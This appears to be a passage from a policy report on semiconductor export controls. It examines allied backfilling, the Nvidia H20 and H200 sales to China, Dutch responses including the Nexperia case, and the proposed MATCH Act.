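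| Etching | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, some Chinese firms | Japan's control denies little |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A Korean control would deny only what Micron could not supply |

These are the effects of relaxing controls generally. An exemption for the joint project alone would reduce the share denied to China only by what the project received, unless goods leaked from it.

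The allies can also undercut each other. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Dutch share of the world lithography market grew by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, roughly what Japan lost. If Japan began licensing immersion scanners for China, the Dutch government would have to expect Nikon to try to win back some of that share.

### Has backfilling happened?

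Since 2022, Washington has restricted its toolmakers more tightly than the allies have restricted theirs, so if allied firms have been selling China the tools that American firms no longer can, there should be some evidence by now.

Sales figures show no general shift by Chinese chipmakers away from American suppliers. CSIS's *True Impact* study found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). The same was broadly true of ASML and of the two leading Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. The study attributes this to Chinese chipmakers stockpiling machines from all suppliers before controls tightened. But company totals cannot rule out backfilling, because an American firm can sell more in a booming market and still lose orders to a Japanese competitor.

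Several American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had quickly lost share in Chinese factories to suppliers from third countries, some of which advertised that their products contained no American parts. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public data on the extent of this. They also disclose funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American equipment makers with an interest in the answer. They cite a more independent study, published by the New York Federal Reserve in April 2024. It found that after Washington put Chinese chip companies on its control lists, non-American firms selling to those companies had higher revenue and profits, while the revenue of affected American suppliers fell by 8.6 percent.

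The most detailed figures come from toolmakers' records obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP, and cover sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time. Between 2022 and 2024, these sales fell by 56 percent for the three American firms, to $786 million. The tripled sales on which McGuire's case rests reached $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron. The 50 percent growth reported alongside the tripling was in these sales' share of the two firms' Chinese revenue, so their total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled.

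Not all of that growth is backfilling. ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which no American company makes, so most of its $2.98 billion cannot have replaced American sales. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms, so its $1.23 billion is better evidence of backfilling. The restricted lists also grew during the period. The memory maker YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, so a machine it bought from Tokyo Electron counts as a restricted sale in 2024 but not in early 2022. Some of the American decline may also reflect a shift in sales to other Chinese buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from companies Washington had not yet listed rose by $2 billion.

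Some backfilling has very probably happened, mainly in products where Japanese and American firms compete, but nobody has measured how much. It may also extend to components. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* quotes a complaint that Europe and Japan can supply many of the parts that American firms are barred from selling to Chinese toolmakers.

Chinese toolmakers have also taken sales from foreign ones. Estimates of their share of the home market in 2023 range from 9.6 percent in CSIS's *True Impact* study to 40 percent in Reinsch and colleagues. That gap is too wide to be measurement error alone, so the sources are probably counting different things. The trend is clearer. CSIS's article on localisation reports a rise from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, with a 40 percent share in etching and thin-film deposition. Much of this equipment is probably used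 to make older chips, so these figures are a weaker guide to how much advanced equipment the controls still deny China.

If Washington let American toolmakers sell to China again while Japan kept its controls, American firms would backfill the sales that Japanese firms had to refuse. They might regain customers slowly at first. CSIS's *True Impact* study reports that some Chinese buyers now require suppliers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States, and Reinsch and colleagues doubt that looser rules would restore trust. But a Chinese factory that needed an advanced etching machine, and could not get one from Japan or a Chinese supplier, would probably buy an American one.

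## What did the allies do when Washington loosened chip sales in 2025 and 2026?

In July 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. These decisions are the closest available test of how allies behave when an American company gets an exception, though neither was related to a joint project.

The Dutch government's conduct is the best documented of the three allies. It appears to have kept its controls, and it has resisted American demands to tighten them. Dutch critics of those demands now cite Nvidia's exception as evidence of a double standard.

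### What Washington allowed and what China bought

Nvidia had weakened the H20 chip to fit earlier American export limits, but Washington later restricted it too. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* reports that in July 2025 US officials planned to allow sales again in exchange for China easing its export restrictions on certain rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also defended the sales, saying that the H20 was not "state-of-the-art" and that China might already have equivalent chips.

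A Dutch official could accept the H20 decision without doubting the policy if the chip was too weak to matter, because Washington was then only correcting which chips it restricted. But if Washington gave up the control to get rare earths, the official had to wonder what else it might trade.

Washington's loosening had little time to work. In September 2025, the Chinese government told its firms to stop buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

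On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the Commerce Department would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese firms, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. He said that other American chipmakers, including AMD and Intel, would get similar terms. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20 and far ahead of anything Chinese firms made. The technical case for selling the H20 was therefore much weaker for the H200, although Nvidia had newer chips that it still could not sell to China.

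In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them into the United States, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff before they go on to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

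The buyers then needed permission from Beijing. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

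Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

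At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of it as sales in that quarter. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle for the chips stored there was Chinese policy. About a year after Trump's announcement, Chinese companies probably had tens of thousands of H200s that they could use on the mainland.

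### Would the allies stop believing Washington?

Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington consultancy, predicted in July 2025 that the H20 decision would hurt the United States the next time it asked allies for help. American officials had been asking the Netherlands and Japan to "match" American controls on national security grounds. Kaushik worried that this argument would stop working once Washington showed it might sell to China because "it gets us a better trade deal". He also rejected the technical defence of the decision, saying that 2,700 H20s were enough to match the performance of a supercomputer.

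Kaushik's prediction is about future requests, so it could still be right if the Dutch and Japanese kept every control they already had but became harder to persuade about the next one.

Tan (2026) makes a more direct complaint in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make H200s, and the Netherlands, at considerable cost, gave up selling those machines to China. Washington then let Nvidia sell China the chips made with them. Tan says this makes burden-sharing a "one-way street" and expects allies to stop complying if the United States keeps changing the rules to suit itself. The complaint is slightly overstated, because ASML earns money from TSMC's machines whoever buys the chips. But ASML's share of an H200 sale is indirect and much smaller than Nvidia's.

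ITIF defends the sales, arguing that a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales take revenue from them and fund American research. Sales also tend to keep companies on Nvidia chips, because their developers use Nvidia's CUDA platform and moving to Huawei's equivalent is slow and expensive. ITIF thought the H200 would barely change the balance, because China already had a surplus of computing capacity and about a quarter of the world's total, compared with 44 percent for the United States. It objected only to the 25 percent fee, which makes American chips less competitive.

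FDD, by contrast, reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese AI companies were struggling to improve their models because they lacked advanced computing power. Both accounts may be right, since a country can have idle data centres and still be short of the best chips.

Later events support ITIF's view of Chinese companies better than its view of what American sales can achieve. The stock waiting in Hong Kong suggests that Chinese companies wanted H200s. But Beijing decided how many they could have, and it acted against Nvidia purchases in September 2025, just after Washington had relaxed its own restriction. American sales can hardly keep China dependent if Beijing rations the purchases. H200s installed abroad might have made China more dependent, but since 19 November 2026 the American rule on remote access has required a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant"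 computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

ASML can also use the dependence argument against the allied controls. In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). If Washington accepts that refusing to sell chips helps Huawei, it needs a reason to think that refusing to sell scanners doesn't help Chinese toolmakers. One reason is that lithography machines are much harder to copy than chips are to design. The machines also increase China's capacity to make chips for years. But American officials would have to make that case to an ally just after approving H200 sales to China.

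### The Netherlands

ASML's business in China was large but shrinking as a share of its sales. China provided about €2.7 billion of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 23 percent, according to *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The share had been 42 percent a year earlier (Taipei Times, 2025). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue for 2026 as a whole, or roughly €9 billion if total revenue matches its forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion.

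Most of the change came from growth in sales to other customers. Demand for AI chips and memory raised ASML's total revenue by 55 percent in a year. If both percentages are shares of total revenue, sales to China fell only from about €3.2 billion to €2.7 billion. ASML's managers said they could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and they have negotiated higher prices with core customers from 2027. For now, ASML can probably sell any scanner it may not sell in China to a buyer in Taiwan or South Korea.

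Dutch controls seem to have changed little since before the H20 decision. The last expansion took effect in April 2025 and covered a "very limited" number of technologies, according to ThePrint's *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*. In June 2026 the Netherlands still only partly restricted China's purchases of immersion DUV machines, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. That month, trade minister Sjoerdsma called the checks on sensitive exports "ontzettend robuust" (extremely robust) in Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026).

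A minister's assurance does not show whether officials have been granting licences more generously. Ruling that out would require figures on licence applications and refusals from before and after December 2025.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, believes Dutch policy is already too generous. In April 2026 he wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The letter concerned the NXT:1965i, which Moolenaar wanted the Dutch to treat at least as strictly as the more capable NXT:1980i at every Chinese plant, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*.

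This is the closest thing to a weakening of the Dutch equipment controls since the H200 decision, but it is a poor example of an ally following Washington's lead. The complaint is that the machine falls outside the strictest Dutch treatment, which could be true even if the government had loosened nothing. ASML also had a commercial reason to offer the machine. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and much of that buying came before Trump announced the H200 sales.

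Dutch ministers have spent 2026 publicly arguing about the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma said that its restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The lower house of parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress in early December (Nieuws.nl (2026), *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin*). These objections were to the bill and don't show what the Dutch thought of the H200 sales.

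IO+ describes Dutch critics who complain that their government has let Washington push it around for years while American companies keep getting exemptions. They cite Nvidia, which could sell advanced chips to China by giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. This somewhat supports Kaushik, because the American exception has become part of the Dutch argument against doing more. But it is weak evidence that the exception changed Dutch policy, because the Dutch had other reasons to oppose the bill, and talks on a fuller agreement with Washington had already stalled before the H20 decision.

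### Nexperia

The Dutch learned more about American reversals from Nexperia, a Netherlands-based maker of cheap, older types of chips that belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese technology group. Nexperia's chips control car parts such as airbags and lights, and carmakers cannot replace them quickly because substitutes must pass reliability tests. More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging.

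Washington put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. That did not affect Nexperia until September 2025, when the United States extended the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Tan sets out what followed:

1. By the end of September the Dutch government had used emergency powers from the Cold War to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.
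2. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its territory. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might have to close.
3. Days later Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in their trade war. The United States delayed its ownership rule for a year, and China paused its controls on rare earths.
4. On 1 November China said that it would ease the restrictions on Nexperia's exports. By January 2026 the Dutch government had reversed its takeover as a gesture of goodwill.

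The Dutch government denied that it acted because of American pressure. But Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might get an American exemption if it removed Zhang. If the ownership rule influenced the Dutch government, it took an unusually aggressive step against a Chinese owner partly because of a rule that Washington suspended about a month later in exchange for things it wanted.

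The Netherlands abandoned a restrictive measure after the United States had relaxed a related one. Chinese retaliation explains the reversal at least as well as the American change does, because European carmakers were running out of chips and the Netherlands wanted exports to resume. The case is therefore weak evidence that a joint project would lead allies to loosen their controls. It is also weak evidence of how readily the Dutch would drop a licence requirement for scanners, because the measure concerned control of a company.

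The Nexperia case of October 2025 shows how quickly China can hurt an ally, and that Washington can reach a deal with Beijing without first resolving the ally's problem. A Dutch official deciding whether to keep a control after the US relaxes its own would have good reason to consider both.

In 2026 China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. IO+ points out that ASML could then have to break Chinese rules to obey American law. Beijing could also further restrict exports of raw materials. Neither threat has so far led the Netherlands to drop its equipment controls.

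### Why the Dutch joined Pax Silica

In December 2025, the same month as the H200 announcement, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that want to depend less on China for the materials, machines and skills behind AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, the first signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands took part from the start but did not sign until June 2026.

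Sjoerdsma signed during a visit to Washington, where he had also gone to lobby against the MATCH Act. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes the minister as mainly irritated after talks with the American side. The week before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML that Washington feared one of its EUV machines had ended up in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there.

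The Dutch signature is less surprising given how little it committed the country to. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) explains that members sign a non-binding declaration that does not require them to pay anything or restrict any exports. In return, the Netherlands can discuss supply chains and export controls with other chip-producing countries. Sjoerdsma said membership offered opportunities for the Dutch economy and would strengthen the country's trading position. Dutch firms that work on chip materials and optical chips could gain partners in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The minister also told reporters that the two countries shared the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands.

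Pax Silica is modest evidence that the H20 and H200 decisions did not drive the allies away from Washington. Japan and South Korea signed in the month of the H200 announcement, and the Netherlands signed six months later, during a quarrel. But signing requires so little that it cannot show that a government would accept lost sales for the sake of the group. Pax Silica would not oblige any member to keep its export controls if Washington relaxed its own. A joint project with China would also fit poorly with Pax Silica's purpose, and the other members could fairly ask why they were reducing their reliance on China while the United States built AI with it.

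### Japan and South Korea

None of the accounts of the H20 and H200 decisions cited above covers Japanese or South Korean licensing after July 2025, so they don't show whether either government tightened or relaxed any controls, what its ministers thought of the American reversal, or how China pressured that government. The two countries still matter to the test because the decisions affected their firms and ASML differently.

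For Japan, the most recent detailed sales figures cover Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese buyers in 2024, before both decisions. METI's last known round of additional controls also came before both decisions, so it cannot be a response to either.

Tokyo Electron's American competitors, Lam and Applied Materials, gained nothing from the H20 and H200 decisions, so Japan had less reason to complain than if Washington had relaxed its equipment rules. Even if Japan kept all its controls, that would be weak evidence of what it would do if those two firms could sell freely to Chinese chip plants.

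The H200 decision should have suited South Korea, since the memory inside each chip is most likely Korean. But Washington kept its ban on HBM sold separately, so the episode did not test whether Seoul would restrain its firms voluntarily.

Korean firms were also under little financial pressure to sell more. Huxiu reports that Samsung's preliminary operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 rose almost eightfold in a year, to 107.4 trillion won. That figure covers the whole company and does not break out China, but a memory maker with such profits can forgo Chinese orders more easily than one with idle factories.

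### An easy test

No source cited here records an allied government dropping an export control because Washington had relaxed its own. For the Netherlands, this is fairly good evidence that no published rule was dropped for that reason. Congress was looking for Dutch laxity and Dutch ministers were defending their policy in public, so an open retreat would have been hard to miss. For Japan and South Korea, it is weak evidence, for the reasons above.

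The Dutch result was to be expected from the condition in the previous section, since most parts of that condition pointed towards keeping the controls in 2026.

| Part of the condition | Dutch circumstances in 2025 and 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security value | Few H200s reached mainland China, so limiting its chipmaking still mattered | Favoured keeping the controls |
| Share of supply denied | The H20 and H200 decisions freed no American machines | Neutral |
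| What Washington adds | Congress threatened tighter rules, not looser ones | Favoured keeping the controls |
| Lost sales | ASML could not meet demand from other customers | Favoured keeping the controls |
| Chinese retaliation | Nexperia and the new decrees made Chinese threats more believable | Favoured dropping the controls |

A joint project might come at a worse time, during a slump in spending on AI chips. ASML would then have machines to spare and would need its Chinese customers more. The sharp fall in chip shares in October and November 2026 shows that a slump is a real possibility, although ASML's orders had not yet weakened when it reported in mid-October.

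The test was also short, with only about three months between the first H200 deliveries under Chinese import licences and Nvidia's halt. Dutch and Japanese equipment controls took months to go from announcement to enforcement, and a government that wanted to relax its controls would probably also need time to consult its industry and prepare for American objections. It would have had less reason to hurry here because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

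American pressure during the same period makes the result harder to interpret. American legislators introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, so the Dutch government faced the threat of stricter rules for most of the relevant period. It may have kept its controls because it values them, or because dropping them would have helped the bill pass. The second reason would disappear if Washington relaxed equipment controls for a joint project and also stopped threatening its allies.

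The H200 arrangement resembled a project exemption more than general relief in that Washington chose the buyers, reviewed applications individually and attached security conditions. But it gave allies no say in oversight and no orders for their own firms, and the US government took a quarter of the revenue. A joint project could offer allies both, so their governments might find an exception for it easier to defend at home, provided they helped to negotiate it.

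The more likely damage from looser chip sales is that allies stop adding to their controls, as Kaushik feared. Equipment controls need regular additions because toolmakers bring out new models and chipmakers find new uses for old ones. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese plants, where engineers expose each wafer several times to make advanced chips, including Huawei's, on equipment not designed for them. If the Dutch government kept every current rule but refused to cover the next machine like the NXT:1965i, it would still let China's capacity grow.

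## Could Washington compel the allies to keep their controls?

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, warned in June 2025 that the United States might act alone if allied firms took over sales that American firms had given up. In March 2025 he had said he would skip time-consuming formal talks and tell allies which restrictions he wanted (Export Compliance Daily, *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations*, 2025). Two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the commerce secretary in May that partners Washington tried to bully would "increasingly hedge" towards China (Export Compliance Daily, *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums*, 2025).

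A year after the warning, Washington had still not acted on it. David Feith, a former technology director at the National Security Council, testified in June 2026 that the White House's July 2025 AI plan had called for pressing allies to align with American controls and not backfill, but that the administration had yet to put this into practice (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The MATCH Act would set a deadline in place of Kessler's threat.

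Kessler and the sponsors of the MATCH Act want allied firms to refuse the same sales that American firms refuse. A joint project could lead Washington to ask them to refuse sales that it lets American firms make.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April with one other Republican and two Democrats. One of the Democrats, Andy Kim, had criticised Kessler's approach to allies a year earlier. The bill puts diplomacy before compulsion, which may be why he could support it. It would work as follows:

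1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese facilities that the act covers.
2. They start talks with allied governments immediately. By day 90 they brief Congress on progress and on the incentives they could offer.
3. By day 150, Commerce applies "countrywide controls" to covered equipment made in the United States. Firms then need a licence to sell or service it anywhere in China, and the policy is to deny the licence.
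4. By the same day, the departments certify for each allied country that makes such equipment either that its controls have the same practical effect or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps.
5. If an ally has not aligned, Commerce extends American controls to its equipment, to its firms' servicing work at covered facilities and to their other exports to those facilities.
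6. Commerce may lift these controls once the ally aligns, but must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has "materially weakened" its own.

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the allies would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension.

The equipment list covers every immersion DUV machine, including the NXT:1965i that Moolenaar complained about. It also covers certain etching and deposition tools, including those that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the dies in an HBM stack. Other machines fall under the act if China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make enough of comparable quality to meet 75 percent of their demand. A Chinese tool counts as comparable if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

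The covered facilities are Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, along with all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, several other named chip companies and Chinese toolmakers. The countrywide controls exempt existing plants owned by companies from outside the countries of concern. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep equipping their existing plants in China, but not build new ones there.

Commerce could reach a Dutch or Japanese machine either by claiming jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the use of American parts that the machine needs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee version of the bill, lists DUV light sources among the parts that could be restricted. An ASML subsidiary in California makes such light sources, so Washington could cut off a part that ASML's scanners cannot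 work without.

### Servicing

Rules on servicing matter as much as rules on sales because the Dutch immersion machines already in Chinese plants need constant servicing, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026). The bill's definition of servicing covers repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

When introduced, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was as strict on servicing as the Senate bill. The House committee version then dropped the instruction to deny servicing licences. The bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, kept that change in the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which he offered in June for the annual defence bill.

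*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that negotiators had softened the servicing terms, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban. The outlet is small and relies partly on Bloomberg, but the report is plausible because the House texts already contained the softer rule.

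| Version | Time for allies to align | Possible extension | Servicing of covered plants | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, policy of denial | None |
| House bill as introduced, April 2026 | 150 days | 90 days | Licence required, policy of denial | After five years |
| House committee version and June amendment | 240 days | 60 days | Licence required | After five years |
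| Terms reported in December 2026 | 150 days | Not reported | American permission required | Not reported |

The softer rule would give Washington more discretion in handling a joint project. Commerce could let ASML maintain scanners at an SMIC plant that supplied the project and refuse permission at its other plants. Under a policy of denial, Commerce would have to justify each approval as a departure from the law's stated aim.

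### The bill's position on 5 December

The MATCH Act's sponsors are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 legislators moved to add it along with two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, on AI chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill that month, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

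On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 5 December Congress had not held its final vote but planned to do so in the weeks before the holiday recess, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

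The White House had not publicly endorsed the MATCH Act. A senior European official told reporters that when the EU complained, the White House said only that Congress was leading the effort. In 2025 the White House had backed Nvidia's lobbying to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The MATCH Act now looks likely to pass, but the negotiators could still drop it or change its terms.

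### What the allies object to

The Dutch government objects to the bill's extraterritorial reach, arguing that decisions about Dutch exports are a matter of national sovereignty. Prime Minister Jetten called the bill unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Chen. The lower house of parliament asked Congress in its letter to spare ASML. Some of its members also want European protective measures, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

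Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, where several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video (Xinhua). Germany also has an industrial interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML.

Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that European controls were effective and had "no leakage", but that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely on an equal footing. His claim contradicts the American complaint less directly than it seems to, because American legislators object to sales that Dutch law permits. If ASML sells a scanner to a Chinese plant under a Dutch licence, or without needing one, the sale is not leakage.

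Money is a large part of the objection. IO+, citing the Dutch business daily *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, close to everything it expects to sell in China this year. JPMorgan's estimate is lower, according to 葉. It expects the proposed controls to cut ASML's forecast revenue for 2028 by 10 percent. If China would otherwise provide about 20 percent of that revenue, its expected share in 2026, ASML would lose about half of its Chinese business. Trade minister Sjoerdsma argues that the bill would hurt European industry as a whole (Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

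ASML warns that the bill would speed up China's own toolmakers. The warning assumes that Chinese plants cut off from foreign machines will buy domestic ones. ASML has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is real. Chinese toolmakers improve faster when factories test their machines in production, and a plant with working ASML scanners has little reason to run those tests.

The argument is stronger for some machines than for others. The MATCH Act mainly covers tools that China cannot yet make well, so a plant that lost its scanners might be unable to buy comparable ones for years. A servicing ban would probably cut China's chip production substantially in the short run and give its toolmakers more eager customers in the long run. How an ally weighs those effects depends partly on how soon it expects AI to matter militarily.

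Japan has as much reason for concern as the Netherlands, since Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same compliance demands. The accounts of the dispute cited here quote no Japanese or South Korean official, though, so they don't show whether either government accepts the bill, opposes it privately or is leaving the argument to the Dutch. The Japanese government's earlier worries about Chinese retaliation and lost customers would presumably apply to a wider control too.

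South Korea's interests are more mixed. The exception for existing foreign-owned plants protects its memory makers' largest investments in China. But the act treats any country that makes covered equipment or components as an "allied supplier country". If South Korea qualified and did not align its controls, Commerce would also have to bar South Korea's other exports to covered facilities, including HBM for Huawei. The American HBM rule already blocks those sales, but the act would make it harder for a later administration to permit them.

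### Equal treatment as the sponsors' answer

The sponsors answer that they are asking allied firms to accept only what American firms already accept. Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office promises a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). The Senate sponsors say that controls will "apply uniformly" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

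The evidence of backfilling discussed earlier makes their case reasonable, and there is little reason to think a Japanese etching machine in a Chinese plant is less dangerous than an American one. Equal treatment addresses the suspicion that Washington wants to take business from its allies, though not the Dutch point about who may regulate Dutch exports.

The House texts bar Commerce from extending the deadline in a way that would harm the "technology leadership" of American companies relative to allied ones. They contain no clause protecting Dutch or Japanese companies from an advantage that Washington gives their American competitors.

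### Compelling allies while exempting American firms

Suppose the United States and China agree on a joint AI project, and Washington licenses Lam and Applied Materials to equip a Chinese plant that makes chips for it. Suppose Washington also wants the Netherlands and Japan to keep refusing Chinese orders, including orders from the project.

Current American law would allow Washington to do this. The foreign direct product rule applies whether or not American firms are making similar sales. Commerce could remove the Netherlands and Japan from its list of exempt countries and approve Lam's licences on the same day. ASML and Tokyo Electron would have little chance of overturning the decision in an American court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

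For memory chips, Washington would need to do even less, because South Korea has no exemption to remove. The Commerce Department could license Micron to supply the project and deny licenses to Samsung and SK Hynix.

The MATCH Act would make it harder for Washington to exempt its own toolmakers from the equipment controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes it as an attempt to write the controls into law. The Senate text would require Commerce to apply a policy of denial to both American and allied equipment. A general relaxation for American toolmakers would then break the law, and a licence for the project would be hard to reconcile with it unless Congress wrote an exception. The House committee version would require only a presumption of denial, which an applicant can overcome, so Commerce might be able to license individual machines for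 the project.

Relaxing chip controls would mostly fall outside the act, but one clause in the Senate bill could unintentionally restrict a joint project. The clause covers facilities of any entity that has a "joint development or research agreement" with Huawei, SMIC or another named company. If the project's operating body signed a research agreement with Huawei, the body's data centre in Shanghai would count as a covered facility, and Commerce would have to apply comprehensive restrictions to it. Those restrictions could block the American AI chips that the project was set up to use. The House committee version omits this clause.

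An ally that wanted to copy the American exemption would also have a legal problem. The Senate bill measures an ally's controls against a standard fixed in the act, not against current American practice. If the Dutch government licensed a scanner for the project, Commerce could find that the Netherlands had materially weakened its controls, even if Washington had licensed an etching machine for the same project. The House committee version lets Commerce base such a finding on licensing practice alone. Since American officials make the finding, they could choose which Dutch licences to penalise and which to overlook.

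Exempting American companies would be very damaging politically, because the sponsors would lose their best argument, which is equal treatment. European governments have reacted strongly even to a bill that promises it. President Macron, standing beside Jetten, said that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure. These governments would probably react at least as strongly to a rule that reserved Chinese orders for American companies. Members of Congress who want to keep equipment out of China would also dislike the exemption.

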